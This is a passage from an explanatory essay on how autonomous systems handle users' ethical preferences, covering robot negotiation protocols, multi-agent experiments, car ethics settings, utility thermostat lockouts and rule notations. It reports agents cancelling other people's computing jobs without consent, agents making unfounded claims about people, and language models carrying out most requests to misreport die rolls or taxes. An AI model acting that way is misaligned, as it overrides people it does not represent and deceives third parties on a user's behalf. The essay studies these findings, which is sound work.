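A third-party auditor checks that the other elements work as defined, without taking part in the exchange. It focuses mainly on the Mediator, which is supposed to keep outcomes legal even if the system doesn't fully comply by itself. Boltz and colleagues want the auditor to be a neutral institution, such as a body authorised by the state.

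The person has less control than the description of the Connector suggests. The Mediator has its own model of her and may use it when settling a conflict that somebody else started. If she corrects her profile, the correction must also reach this model, or the Mediator will keep trading away things she no longer wants to give up.

### A patient who gives up her priority

In the hospital example, the robot that registers patients would carry each patient's Connector, clinicians would have Connectors of their own, and an ethics committee would act as auditor. Boltz and colleagues don't specify the sequence of messages by which a patient would give way to an elderly one, but it could go like this:

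1. A woman with a broken wrist registers with the robot, and the triage software places her third in line.
2. She tells her Connector that she would give way to an elderly patient whose case is no more urgent than hers. The Connector passes the offer to the Mediator.
3. The Mediator checks whether the law on triage allows someone with her injury to wait longer.
4. It searches the models of the other patients and finds an elderly man in sixth place.
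5. It considers the clinicians. If the change would keep a doctor past the end of his shift, and his Connector has recorded an objection to overtime, the Mediator has to weigh that as well.
6. It asks the triage software to make the change. The woman's Connector shows her the new waiting time and lets her withdraw the offer.
7. The ethics committee later reviews a record of such changes.

The change in step 6 can be made in two ways, and one of them delays patients who didn't offer to wait. If the woman and the man exchange places, she drops to sixth and the patients in fourth and fifth place stay where they are. If he moves in just ahead of her, she drops only to fourth, and those two patients each move back one place. The Mediator should probably allow only a straight exchange unless the others agree, though even an exchange would delay those two patients if his treatment takes much longer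 than hers.

A patient's condition can also change while she waits. If the woman's hand goes numb, she needs her old place back, but someone else now has it. Boltz and colleagues accept that a protocol must support renegotiation, and they also want its design to account for transactional properties, which here would mean that either both patients move or neither does.

Nobody has built this design. The triage robot comes from a real research project, but Boltz and colleagues list much unfinished work on the rest. The two sides need defined interfaces and a negotiation protocol. Every decision would pass through two extra programs, and the resulting delay has to be short enough for the task. A few seconds matter little at a registration desk but a great deal when two cars are approaching the same parking space.

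Boltz and colleagues also expect that giving people more influence will create opportunities for abuse, but they give no examples. In an emergency department, a relative might press a patient to give up her place, another patient might pay her for it, or a hospital behind on its targets might set everyone's default to generous.

The paper requires a fallback for cases where the user's ethics, the law and the system's goals conflict, which may minimise the system's role or block it altogether. That works in the emergency department, where patients can already queue for a nurse instead of using the robot. Where a service has no human staff, blocking the system leaves the user without the service. The paper also leaves open who should own and run the Connector, a question that matters most when something goes wrong.

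### Negotiating from ranks

Researchers connected with the Exosoul group have since built a negotiation protocol, though for simpler conflicts than triage. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that guides visitors around a shopping mall. It is taking Alice and a small child to a bathroom that they need urgently when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts and asks it to take him to the pharmacy. The robot holds both users' ethical profiles and works out who should go first by negotiating on behalf of each in turn.

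A profile contains ranks from 1 to 5 for how strongly the user wants precedence to go to people in various conditions:

| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The person who interrupts makes the first offer, which consists of his goal and one condition that applies to him. Each later offer from the same person adds one more condition. The robot evaluates an offer with the ranks of the person who receives it:

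*U* = (receiver's ranks for the conditions the sender has disclosed) − (receiver's ranks for all of the receiver's own conditions)

If *U* is above zero, the receiver accepts and the sender gets the robot. Otherwise the receiver makes a counter-offer, or quits if she has no further conditions to disclose. When someone quits, the robot applies a default rule such as first come, first served.

For Alice and Bob, the negotiation takes two steps.

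1. Bob discloses that he is elderly. Alice ranks that at 2. Her own conditions, the child and the urgency, add up to 4 + 3 = 7, so *U* = 2 − 7 = −5 and she rejects the offer.
2. Alice discloses the child. Bob ranks that at 5 and his own age at 4, so *U* = 5 − 4 = 1 and he accepts. The robot carries on to the bathroom.

Each calculation uses only one person's ranks, so the robot never has to assume that a 5 from Alice means as much as a 5 from Bob. Nobody knows how to compare the two. The agreement also has a clear meaning, which is that Bob gives way by his own standards.

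The order in which Alice discloses her conditions matters, however. Suppose she starts with the urgency. Bob ranks it at 3 against his own 4, so *U* = −1. He has nothing more to disclose, so he quits, and the robot stays with Alice under the first come, first served rule. She gets the same result as before, but by default. Bob would have given way to a child, but the negotiation ended before the robot disclosed to his side that there was one.

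If the robot is serving Bob and Alice interrupts, she might not get the robot if she mentions the urgency first. Under the published formula, Bob quits at once because he has only one condition, and the default lets him keep the robot. Yet by his own ranks, her two conditions are worth 8 and his is worth 4. The paper's verbal description of the rule seems to let Bob disclose his age before he quits, in which case Alice could go on to mention the child and win. The rule shouldn't allow two readings that give the robot to different people.

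### What a selfish profile gains

A user can exploit the first-come, first-served default, as the same reversed situation shows. The robot is serving Bob when Alice interrupts and mentions her child. With the ranks in the table, Bob gives way. But if he has ranked elderly people at 5 and everyone else at 1, Alice's child and urgency together are worth 2 to him, against 5 for his age, so he refuses. Alice also refuses, because she values his age at 2, against 7 for her own circumstances. Bob then keeps the robot by default because he was using it first.

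A selfish profile therefore protects a user the robot is already serving from interruption by almost everyone, except people who have all her conditions and others too. It helps a user who interrupts much less, because the robot stays with the current user when there is a deadlock.

Reichert and colleagues include some protection against false claims. The robot can, for example, scan a boarding pass to confirm that someone is about to miss a flight. But Bob hasn't lied about his age, and no scan can reveal an insincere rank. They argue that profiles don't privilege their owners, because the ranks apply to everyone in the same condition. That is persuasive for urgency, since anyone may be in a hurry one day and not the next. It is much less persuasive for age, because an elderly man filling in his profile knows that he will be elderly every time the robot uses it.

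Replacing the default with a coin toss would halve what a user gains by acting strategically, but it would also needlessly interrupt people on their way to the bathroom. Reichert and colleagues assume for now that users cooperate, and leave strategic behaviour to future work.

Even sincere ranks can produce odd results, because the method adds them up. Alice ranks people with health conditions highest, at 5, but she would still refuse to give way to one because her child and her hurry add up to 7. In general, someone with several minor conditions beats someone with one serious condition. The method also handles courtesy badly. If Alice and Bob would each give way to the other, the first offer wins. That offer always comes from the person interrupting, so the robot turns around even though both users would have been content for it to carry on.

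Reichert and colleagues tested the method on ten invented users, running each of the 45 possible pairs in both roles. The program's results matched all 90 outcomes they had worked out by hand from the profiles and conditions. In separate speed tests with up to 100 ranks per profile, a decision took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, including roughly one second to start the software that holds the second user's data.

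These results show that the program applies its rules correctly and fast enough for a robot in a mall. They can't show that the rules are fair, because the researchers derived the expected answers from the same profiles that the program used. The test used a simulated robot and no real people, so it is also unknown whether a real person in Bob's position would give way when his ranks require it, or accept losing the robot when they don't.

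### Two robots at an elevator

An earlier system gives each user a separate robot. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) describes an airport where robots push passengers in wheelchairs and each elevator holds only one wheelchair. When two robots need the same elevator, they exchange offers, and each robot evaluates the other's offers using its own user's profile.

The test for accepting an offer is the same as in the mall, but two other rules are better. A robot first discloses the condition that its user ranks highest, and a robot that has run out of conditions sends an empty offer, which lets the other continue. Either rule would have helped in the mall. Under the first, Alice's side would have disclosed her child before her urgency. Under the second, Bob's side would have stayed in the negotiation long enough to receive her second offer.

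Memon and colleagues ran their software on two real Turtlebot robots, small wheeled machines used in research. They invented ten people with up to eight conditions each, and gave them different ranks for an airport and a hospital. Each of the 45 pairs negotiated four times in each setting:

| | Airport | Hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that ended in agreement | 140 of 180 (77.8%) | 132 of 180 (73.3%) |
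| Runs that ended without agreement | 40 of 180 (22.2%) | 48 of 180 (26.7%) |

Negotiations took 0.67 seconds on average. Each pair always got the same result in the same setting, so the runs amount to 35 and 33 separate agreements among 45 pairs. As in the later study, all results matched those the researchers had worked out by hand.

The default, which the system's maker chose, therefore settled roughly a quarter of the conflicts. Negotiation reduces the influence of that choice but doesn't remove it. More agreement wouldn't necessarily be better, since some pairs fail to agree because neither person will give way, and the software should report that.

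Some of the agreements depend on very small differences in score. In the hospital, a 67-year-old man gives way to a pregnant athlete with an injured leg. If one matches the published conditions to ranks in the most natural way, she scores 14 points under his ranking and he scores 13. The conditions they share cancel out, leaving her pregnancy and crowd stress (3 + 1) against his age and difficulty with the language (1 + 2). Had he ranked pregnancy at 2 instead of 3, the scores would have tied and he would not have given way. Park and colleagues' repeated survey showed that people's answers shift within two weeks, and a one-point difference is well within that variation. When the result is this narrow, a cautious system could ask the man, if he has time to answer.

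The two arrangements also expose different information. With two robots, each user's profile stays with that user's robot and the robots exchange only the relevant conditions. But the athlete's robot may have to tell a stranger's robot that she is pregnant to get her an elevator, and if she withholds this, she risks losing the elevator. The single robot in the mall tells the other user nothing, but it has to hold the complete data of two strangers at once, and both must trust it to keep their records separate and delete them.

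### More than two people

Neither system has settled a conflict among three people. Reichert and colleagues suggest running several two-person negotiations and combining the results, but nobody has yet designed a policy for combining them. The policy can't simply follow the individual results, because these may form a cycle in which, for example, A prevails over B, B over C, and C over A.

Suppose Ann has a child, Ben is elderly and Cem is injured. Ann gives way to elderly people but not to injured people. Ben gives way to injured people but not to people with children. Cem gives way to people with children but not to elderly people. Ann then yields to Ben, Ben to Cem, and Cem to Ann. Each pair sincerely agrees on who goes first, but the three agreements form a cycle, so they don't determine whom the robot should serve first.

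*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from largely the same group, still lists negotiation among several parties as an open problem. It adds that the procedure matters ethically as well as the result, since people may reasonably reject an outcome if they had no say in who took part, who represented them or what the system disclosed. In its example, a drone that monitors wildlife flies near houses. The residents care about their privacy but don't use the drone, so they may have no profile and no software to represent them.

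### One agent for everyone, or one each

AI agents can negotiate without ranks by explaining their users' needs to one another in ordinary language. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether this works when each person has a separate agent. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that received everyone's requests, in 77 scenarios with up to five models. In each scenario, people wanted different things from a shared resource, and sensible compromises were available.

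The table gives average results for two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order. The agents in these teams could message each other.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent each | One agent for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
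| Test machines needed by 4 programmers before a software release | Value of the changes released, compared with the best possible | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| Fully booked clinic calendar, with 17 to 52 agents in a team | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% |
| Group food order or trip for 4 to 16 people | One person's explicit request honoured | About half the coordinator's rate | About twice the team's rate |

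The teams failed in different ways. When they had to share a computing budget, many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. In one four-person scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that language models process) and the budget was 100 million. One researcher had told her agent that Friday would be fine for her job, and another had told his to drop as many of his jobs as necessary. The agents therefore had the information they needed for a good compromise, but one of them had to take responsibility for proposing it.

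Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5's agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5's never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A score for the group as a whole can therefore reward an agent for overriding people it doesn't represent.

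At the clinic, an urgent patient could get an appointment only if the agent moved someone with a routine one. Many agents avoided this. Opus 5 agents tended to book the urgent patient for a later day, while Sonnet 5 agents offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. In the scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, so lack of information was often not the reason. Opus 5 teams also succeeded more often without messaging: 81.0% of the time when they could share only patient notes and the calendar, compared with 69.5% when they could also send messages.

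The group orders failed mostly because of timing. In each scenario one person made a specific request, for example to eat early because of a medication schedule. In 94% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, someone had sent this request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had the request in view in only 47% to 67% of cases, because it often ordered while messages were still waiting. Agents also edited the shared order against the person's request in 65% to 77% of runs. In more than half the runs with Claude models, an agent made an unfounded claim about someone. Another language model identified those claims, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones, so the exact rate is uncertain.

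### What a person's own agent is worth

These results are weaker evidence against giving everyone a separate representative than they appear, because the coordinator in the experiments was unusually good. It could see everyone's requests and had no interests of its own, and in the computing scenarios it was instructed to do its best for everyone. A coordinator that belongs to an airline or a shopping platform might have other instructions. The experiments also didn't measure the benefits of having one's own agent, which can withhold private facts, object to a decision, and explain afterwards why its user lost.

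Still, a representative is of limited use if it doesn't get results. The group orders counted as successful when one particular person got what she had asked for, and this happened about half as often when she had her own agent. She missed out because her agent or someone else's handled her request badly, not because she gave something up for the good of the group.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an even clearer case of agents failing their own users. Each agent had one job to complete and chose between two servers. In one test, nine jobs remained for the last round. Server A could take six and server B two, so eight could have finished. But whenever agents using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 knew that A had just recovered from a failure and had an explanation of how the server recovers, all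 nine chose A. Six jobs finished and B went unused. Each agent had a six in nine chance of success with A, but would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched to B.

A selfish but careful agent would have done better for its user and for the group. The agents crowded together because they ran on the same model, received the same text and reached the same conclusion. In another experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent in a group a different number without telling it how to use the number. With two other models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, the agents then spread across both servers and completed more jobs.

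Much of the loss in teams may therefore come from poor coordination, which designers can try to fix without taking anyone's agent away. Paliskara and colleagues had some success with this:

- **Clinic:** They told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information that came from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, which is better than the coordinators did.
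- **Group orders:** They blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. When they reran orders that had previously failed, 73.1% of Opus 5's and 62.3% of Sonnet 5's now honoured the request. Rerunning them without the block gave 45.5% and 30.3%. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference.
- **Computing budget:** They added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and ranked everyone's by value. These teams beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of sixteen.
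- **Software release:** They gave everyone the release manager's order of priority and had a lead drop the last change on the list. The teams reached 97%, though from only five runs per scenario.

The last two comparisons favour the teams, because the coordinator didn't get the same guidance. But all four fixes keep a separate agent for each person and add something shared, such as a procedure, a check or a lead. Boltz and colleagues propose roughly this division of labour between Connectors and a Mediator. The experiments didn't test that architecture, but they suggest that Connectors talking among themselves would not be enough.

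Someone still has to decide what the shared part does. In the software release, a manager had the authority to make one programmer's work wait, and the lead for the computing budget had instructions that giving someone nothing was a normal outcome. Colleagues who share an employer's budget can probably accept that. Patients, or strangers at an elevator, have no common manager, and a lead that ranked them by value would be making the kind of judgment they wanted a representative to contest. For them, a designer might let the shared software enforce only procedure, such as reading every claim before deciding, and leave whose need is greater to the people's own profiles and to rules that bind everyone.

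A procedure can also protect people who have no agent in the dispute. At the clinic, patients with routine appointments weren't on the phone when someone else's agent took their slots, but the clinic's rules required whoever took a slot to find its previous holder a new one before closing the call.

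## Limits set by society

The clinic could make that rule because it runs the calendar. Nobody runs a public road that way, and the people a car endangers have usually never dealt with its owner or maker. Hard ethics, meaning the limits that law and settled social rules place on every system, is supposed to protect them. New machines may not have a settled rule yet, so someone has to decide how much of the choice to leave to the user.

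### An ethics setting for cars

In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor would leave users a lot of control. They imagine a self-driving car with a knob that sets how it behaves in an unavoidable crash. The altruist setting favours people outside the car, the egoist setting favours its passengers, and the setting in between treats every life as equally important. The manufacturer has to supply the knob and make sure that the car follows the chosen setting.

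A knob in a self-driving car could let the user set how heavily a passenger's death counts relative to a stranger's. Suppose the car can swerve, with a 30% chance of killing its only passenger, or brake in a straight line, with a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian. If both deaths count equally, the car swerves. If the passenger's death counts double, the weighted risk is 0.6 for swerving and 0.5 for braking, so the car brakes. The decision changes once the passenger's death counts for more than about 1.67 times the pedestrian's, and a user who sets the knob before a trip can hardly know where such thresholds lie.

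Contissa and colleagues also see a legal advantage in letting passengers choose. Many legal systems excuse a person who sacrifices someone else's life to save her own in an emergency, but a manufacturer that decided years earlier whom its cars would hit could hardly claim that excuse. It is doubtful that the passenger could either, since she too made her choice in advance and under no pressure.

### The case for one setting for everyone

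Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, argue that if drivers could choose their cars' ethics settings, most would end up with cars that put their own occupants first, and drivers would be less safe as a result. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither were selfish.

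Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a car that minimises total harm exposes its owner to one unit of risk a year, because it will occasionally sacrifice her to save several other people. An egoist car spares her that unit but adds three units to the other driver's risk. Each cell gives the first driver's risk and then the second driver's:

| | Second car minimises harm | Second car protects its owner |
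| --- | --- | --- |
| First car minimises harm | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| First car protects its owner | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Whatever the second driver does, the first lowers her own risk by one unit if she switches to the egoist setting. The second driver can reason the same way, so both end up with a risk of 3 units when they could have had 1. A law requiring every car to minimise harm would therefore serve each driver's own interest, even though either of them would break it if she could.

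The dilemma depends on how selfish people are. With these numbers, a driver who gives the other person's risk more than a third of the weight she gives her own will keep the harm-minimising setting whatever others choose. Gogoll and Müller expect even well-meaning drivers to abandon it, because they won't want to bear the risk created by everyone else's selfishness.

The numbers are also the same for both drivers, but road users differ. A cyclist who never rides in a car gains from the mandatory setting and gives up nothing. Someone who always travels alone gives up more than a parent with three children on board, because a car set to save the most lives will more often sacrifice a lone passenger. Most drivers could still gain, but on some roads the rule doesn't suit everyone.

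Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a minimum standard more than a single setting. A passenger who wants her car to put her at extra risk to spare strangers makes nobody else on the road worse off. Lawmakers would have a reason to stop her only if someone else, such as her child, were in the car.

### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of nearly 2,000 people in the United States. In one, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People approved of others buying cars that would make this sacrifice but were much less keen to buy one themselves, especially when they imagined a family member riding with them.

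The respondents answered as people in a prisoner's dilemma would be expected to, except that they did not welcome a law that binds everyone. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

One possible reason is that the payoff table leaves out the option of keeping an old car, which no setting governs, for someone who dislikes the mandatory setting. Bonnefon and colleagues worried about this because, if self-driving cars prevent most accidents, a rule that puts buyers off could cause more deaths than it prevents in the rare crashes it covers. The respondents answered in 2015, when nobody could buy these cars, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what customers would do today.

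### Who decides how cars share out risk

Germany has chosen common rules for self-driving cars. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by its transport ministry rejected any distinction between potential victims by age, sex or physical condition. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a car's safety system to avoid and reduce harm and to put human life first. If the system cannot avoid endangering someone's life, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics, which rules out a setting that spares the young. It is less clear whether being the passenger counts as a personal characteristic.

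A rule that applies to everyone takes the decision away from the passenger, but she can still have a say in that rule as a citizen. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, find this idea in a 2020 report by fourteen experts appointed by the European Commission. The experts demand that users have control over their movements, and they make inclusive public deliberation one of the report's eight principles. Santoni de Sio and Fossa treat influence over transport policy as a part of autonomy in its own right. They warn that designers and manufacturers may otherwise make decisions they have neither the right nor any particular competence to make.

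The debate has also moved from rare dilemmas to ordinary driving. A car that gives a cyclist more room while overtaking moves closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts risk from one person to another even if nobody crashes. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes software that estimates the risk each possible path poses to everyone nearby. The software then chooses a path by weighing principles such as low total risk, equal treatment and concern for whoever is worst off, but someone still has to decide how much weight each principle gets.

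Crash knobs have only been proposed, but drivers can already adjust everyday risk. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called "Mad Max" to its driver assistance software, with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the existing "Hurry" profile. Reuters reported that the US road safety regulator had asked the company for information. The human driver remains responsible for the car, but other road users bear part of the risk and had no say in the profile. A regulator could reasonably limit how aggressively a car may drive under such a profile, and let the driver choose her route, her destination and how gently the car brakes.

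### Locked thermostats in Colorado

Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that on August 30, 2022, the utility Xcel Energy locked 22,000 customers in Colorado out of their thermostats for hours, leaving them unable to override the temperature setting. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's house when it was over 90°F (32°C) outside, but the thermostat showed a message about an "energy emergency" and stayed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

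The customers were members of AC Rewards, which paid them $100 for joining and $25 a year to let Xcel adjust their thermostats when demand was high. According to CPR News (2022), Xcel had done this 35 times in six years and had always let households refuse. On that day its Comanche 3 power plant failed suddenly, and the company said it had no time to give notice.

The contract and the advertising differed on what members had agreed to. Xcel Energy's terms for Minnesota, from a 2019 regulatory filing, let customers opt out of "Voluntary Events" but not "Mandatory Events". Xcel could call a mandatory event only after the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid had declared that a supplier could no longer meet expected demand. Colorado's terms may have differed. The programme's public website described it as help on "the hottest summer days" and, as CPR News noted, did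 not mention equipment failures. An Xcel vice president pointed out that the programme was voluntary. Talarico said he had not known that the company could lock him out.

Some people said they had never joined. Denver7 spoke to Thomas Nunley, who had received no rewards but still lost control of his thermostat, and to Lisa Bledsoe, who paid $99 for a technician because she thought her air conditioner was broken. Bledsoe was not in AC Rewards, but about ten years earlier she had joined an older Xcel programme that switches air conditioners off and on. Her case supports making permissions expire unless the user renews them.

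Xcel said it might use its programmes more often and would look for ways to communicate better. The lockout doesn't seem to have stopped people from joining. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports over 6,300 new AC Rewards participants in the first nine months of the year. However, most of that period came before the lockout, and the figure leaves out anyone who quit.

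The advertising remained confusing. An undated Xcel Energy sign-up page for Colorado promises that members can "opt out of any event, any time". Google tells owners of its Nest thermostats that Xcel may call a "critical" event at any hour, but doesn't explain whether they can override it. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) reports another lockout in August 2026, when AC Rewards stopped a Colorado woman from setting her thermostat below 79°F while the grid was under strain.

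There is a decent case for suspending the override in a real emergency. Each household that turns its cooling back up gains some comfort and adds only slightly to the danger of a blackout, but if they all do it, they may all lose power. Gogoll and Müller see the same problem on the road. In Colorado, however, the rule bound fewer than 2% of Xcel's electricity customers in the state, who numbered 1.3 million according to Boston 25 News. Those few customers carried this part of the burden for $25 a year, or roughly $4 for each of the earlier adjustments, which they had been free to refuse.

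That makes it more important to get consent honestly. The sign-up screen should have stated that Xcel could lock the thermostat, who could declare an emergency, and how hot the house might get. Minnesota's requirement that someone outside the utility declare the emergency is a sensible safeguard, because a utility that makes that decision itself can use the lock to cover for poor maintenance. A lock that stays on even when the house reaches 88°F also needs an exception, because that much heat can be dangerous for a frail resident.

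### Writing norms as rules with exceptions

Engineers have a notation for rules like this. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express, take the form "when this happens, then do that", followed by exceptions that begin with "unless". Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, use the example of a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. In simplified form, the rule is:

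```
when the user asks for open curtains then open them
   unless the user is undressed then refuse and explain why
      unless the user is highly distressed then open them
```

The later exception takes priority over the earlier one. If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains. If she is undressed but calm, it refuses, to protect her privacy. If she is undressed and very upset, perhaps because she feels shut in, it opens them.

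To turn a value into a rule, developers first look for something the machine can check. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) do this for a network of body sensors that monitors patients. They use consent as a measurable stand-in for autonomy, and from it they derive the requirement that the system may read only the sensors the patient has authorised. Rules can also include deadlines. One of theirs requires the system to explain any change in its behaviour within two minutes.

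Rules that are sensible individually may still conflict. For example, a patient might ask the network to stop monitoring her while her health risk is high. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver, but another forbids this because she has asked for privacy and has not agreed to involve anyone else. Silva Junior and colleagues use a program that searches the rules for such conflicts before anyone installs the system. In their case study, it found that a patient could withdraw consent while the system was tracking her outdoors. One rule then required tracking to continue and another required it to stop, so the controller could not proceed.

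The program can find the clash, but people have to settle it, usually by writing another exception. Whoever writes the exceptions therefore decides where the user's choice ends, and a designer can easily go too far. For example, the curtain rule stops the robot from opening the curtains while the user is undressed. A woman who lives on the tenth floor with nothing opposite may not mind being undressed with the curtains open, so she should be able to delete that exception. If she lived on the ground floor, passers-by might have an interest in the matter.

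A user should not be able to delete every exception in a rule that protects other people. For example, a designer could program a home thermostat to lock the temperature at 79°F when the grid authority declares an emergency, and to notify the resident within one minute. The thermostat would release the lock if the house was above 82°F or someone in it had a registered medical need. The resident could register the medical need, but only the utility's regulator could change the two temperatures.

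### Cheating through a machine

Rules like these assume that the system knows what the user is asking for. A user who states only a goal may benefit from a broken rule without having asked anyone to break it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people take advantage of this.

Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it through one of three interfaces. One interface let people write a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". Another let them choose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. The third had a seven-position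 dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported the rolls in person | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

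Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's discomfort at seeing themselves as cheats. Writing "if 1, report 6" requires a person to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit expresses only a wish and leaves the method of lying to the program, so she can tell herself that she never asked for a lie.

The drop in honesty from 50% to 15% may partly reflect how many dishonest options each interface offered. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time, and anyone who moved it a single notch from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The conclusion doesn't depend only on this classification, though. The main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers, and full cheating also became more common with the vaguer interfaces.

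Most people instruct an AI agent in words. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die task, they classed about 25% of their own instructions as requests to cheat, much the same as with explicit rules, while independent raters classed 40% that way. Participants did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In another experiment, where participants had to report income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, they did ask machines to cheat slightly more, wanting them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

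Humans and machines differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. All four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are much less capable than today's, so the rates probably don't apply to current agents. The experiment still shows that a person who replaces a human assistant with a compliant machine loses someone who might refuse.

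Köbis and colleagues found that a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness did little to make most of the models more honest. The most effective message was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. The researchers consider this approach hard to scale because someone would have to write such a ban for every task.

For a personal agent, the risk is greatest when users can set only a goal, for instance with a slider for "savings" or a box for the highest acceptable price. Suppose a driver asks for car insurance under 400 euros, and the agent gets it by declaring 8,000 kilometres a year when her records show 14,000. To prevent this, the agent could list the statements it will make in her name and flag any that conflict with the information it has. She would then have to ask for the lie explicitly, which fewer people seem willing to do. But about a quarter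 of participants still cheated when giving explicit rules, and people approve most prompts, so the agent should refuse to submit a figure when it has good evidence that the figure is false, and let her fill in the form herself if she insists.

Letting people choose to do a task themselves may also help. After trying both reporting for themselves and delegating, 74% of participants said they would rather report for themselves next time. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who cheated shared it.

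### Limits the developer sets

Whether an agent refuses to lie for its user depends largely on the company that trained its model. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The version announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) starts from faithfulness to what people intend, and adds harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A model should normally take the user's instructions as the best evidence of what the user wants, but those instructions cannot override the firm limits that OpenAI sets.

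The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out the order of authority in more detail. OpenAI's rules came first, then the instructions of the business that had built a product on the model, and then the user's. Below these were defaults, such as the style of an answer, which the user could change by asking. An airline could therefore restrict its booking assistant to its own flights, and a traveller could not override the restriction.

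Limits that protect other people need a different justification from limits that protect a business. A ban on helping with serious crimes is of the first kind, and its critics can argue about whether that protection justifies it. Restricting an assistant to one airline's flights protects the airline. This is acceptable on the airline's own booking service, but a traveller who thinks the assistant is working for her needs to know about it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes a modest safeguard. Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with, whatever a business has instructed, so that they can look elsewhere.

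OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style in October, because it thinks more capable models need judgement for cases their instructions don't cover. Judgement can handle the case of the tenth-floor curtains better than a fixed rule would. But a user can read a SLEEC rule, predict what the robot will do, and object to a particular exception, which is harder to do with a judgement the model hasn't made yet.

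### Asking the public

Companies have sometimes tried to consult the people their limits affect. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. A model trained on the public's principles did as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.

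The participants fell into two opinion groups, and the researchers kept only principles that both supported. This excluded, among others, a proposal that AI should put individual liberty and personal responsibility ahead of collective welfare. The method therefore worked for principles that hardly anyone disputes, but it did not settle how far an individual's choice should yield to everyone else's interests.

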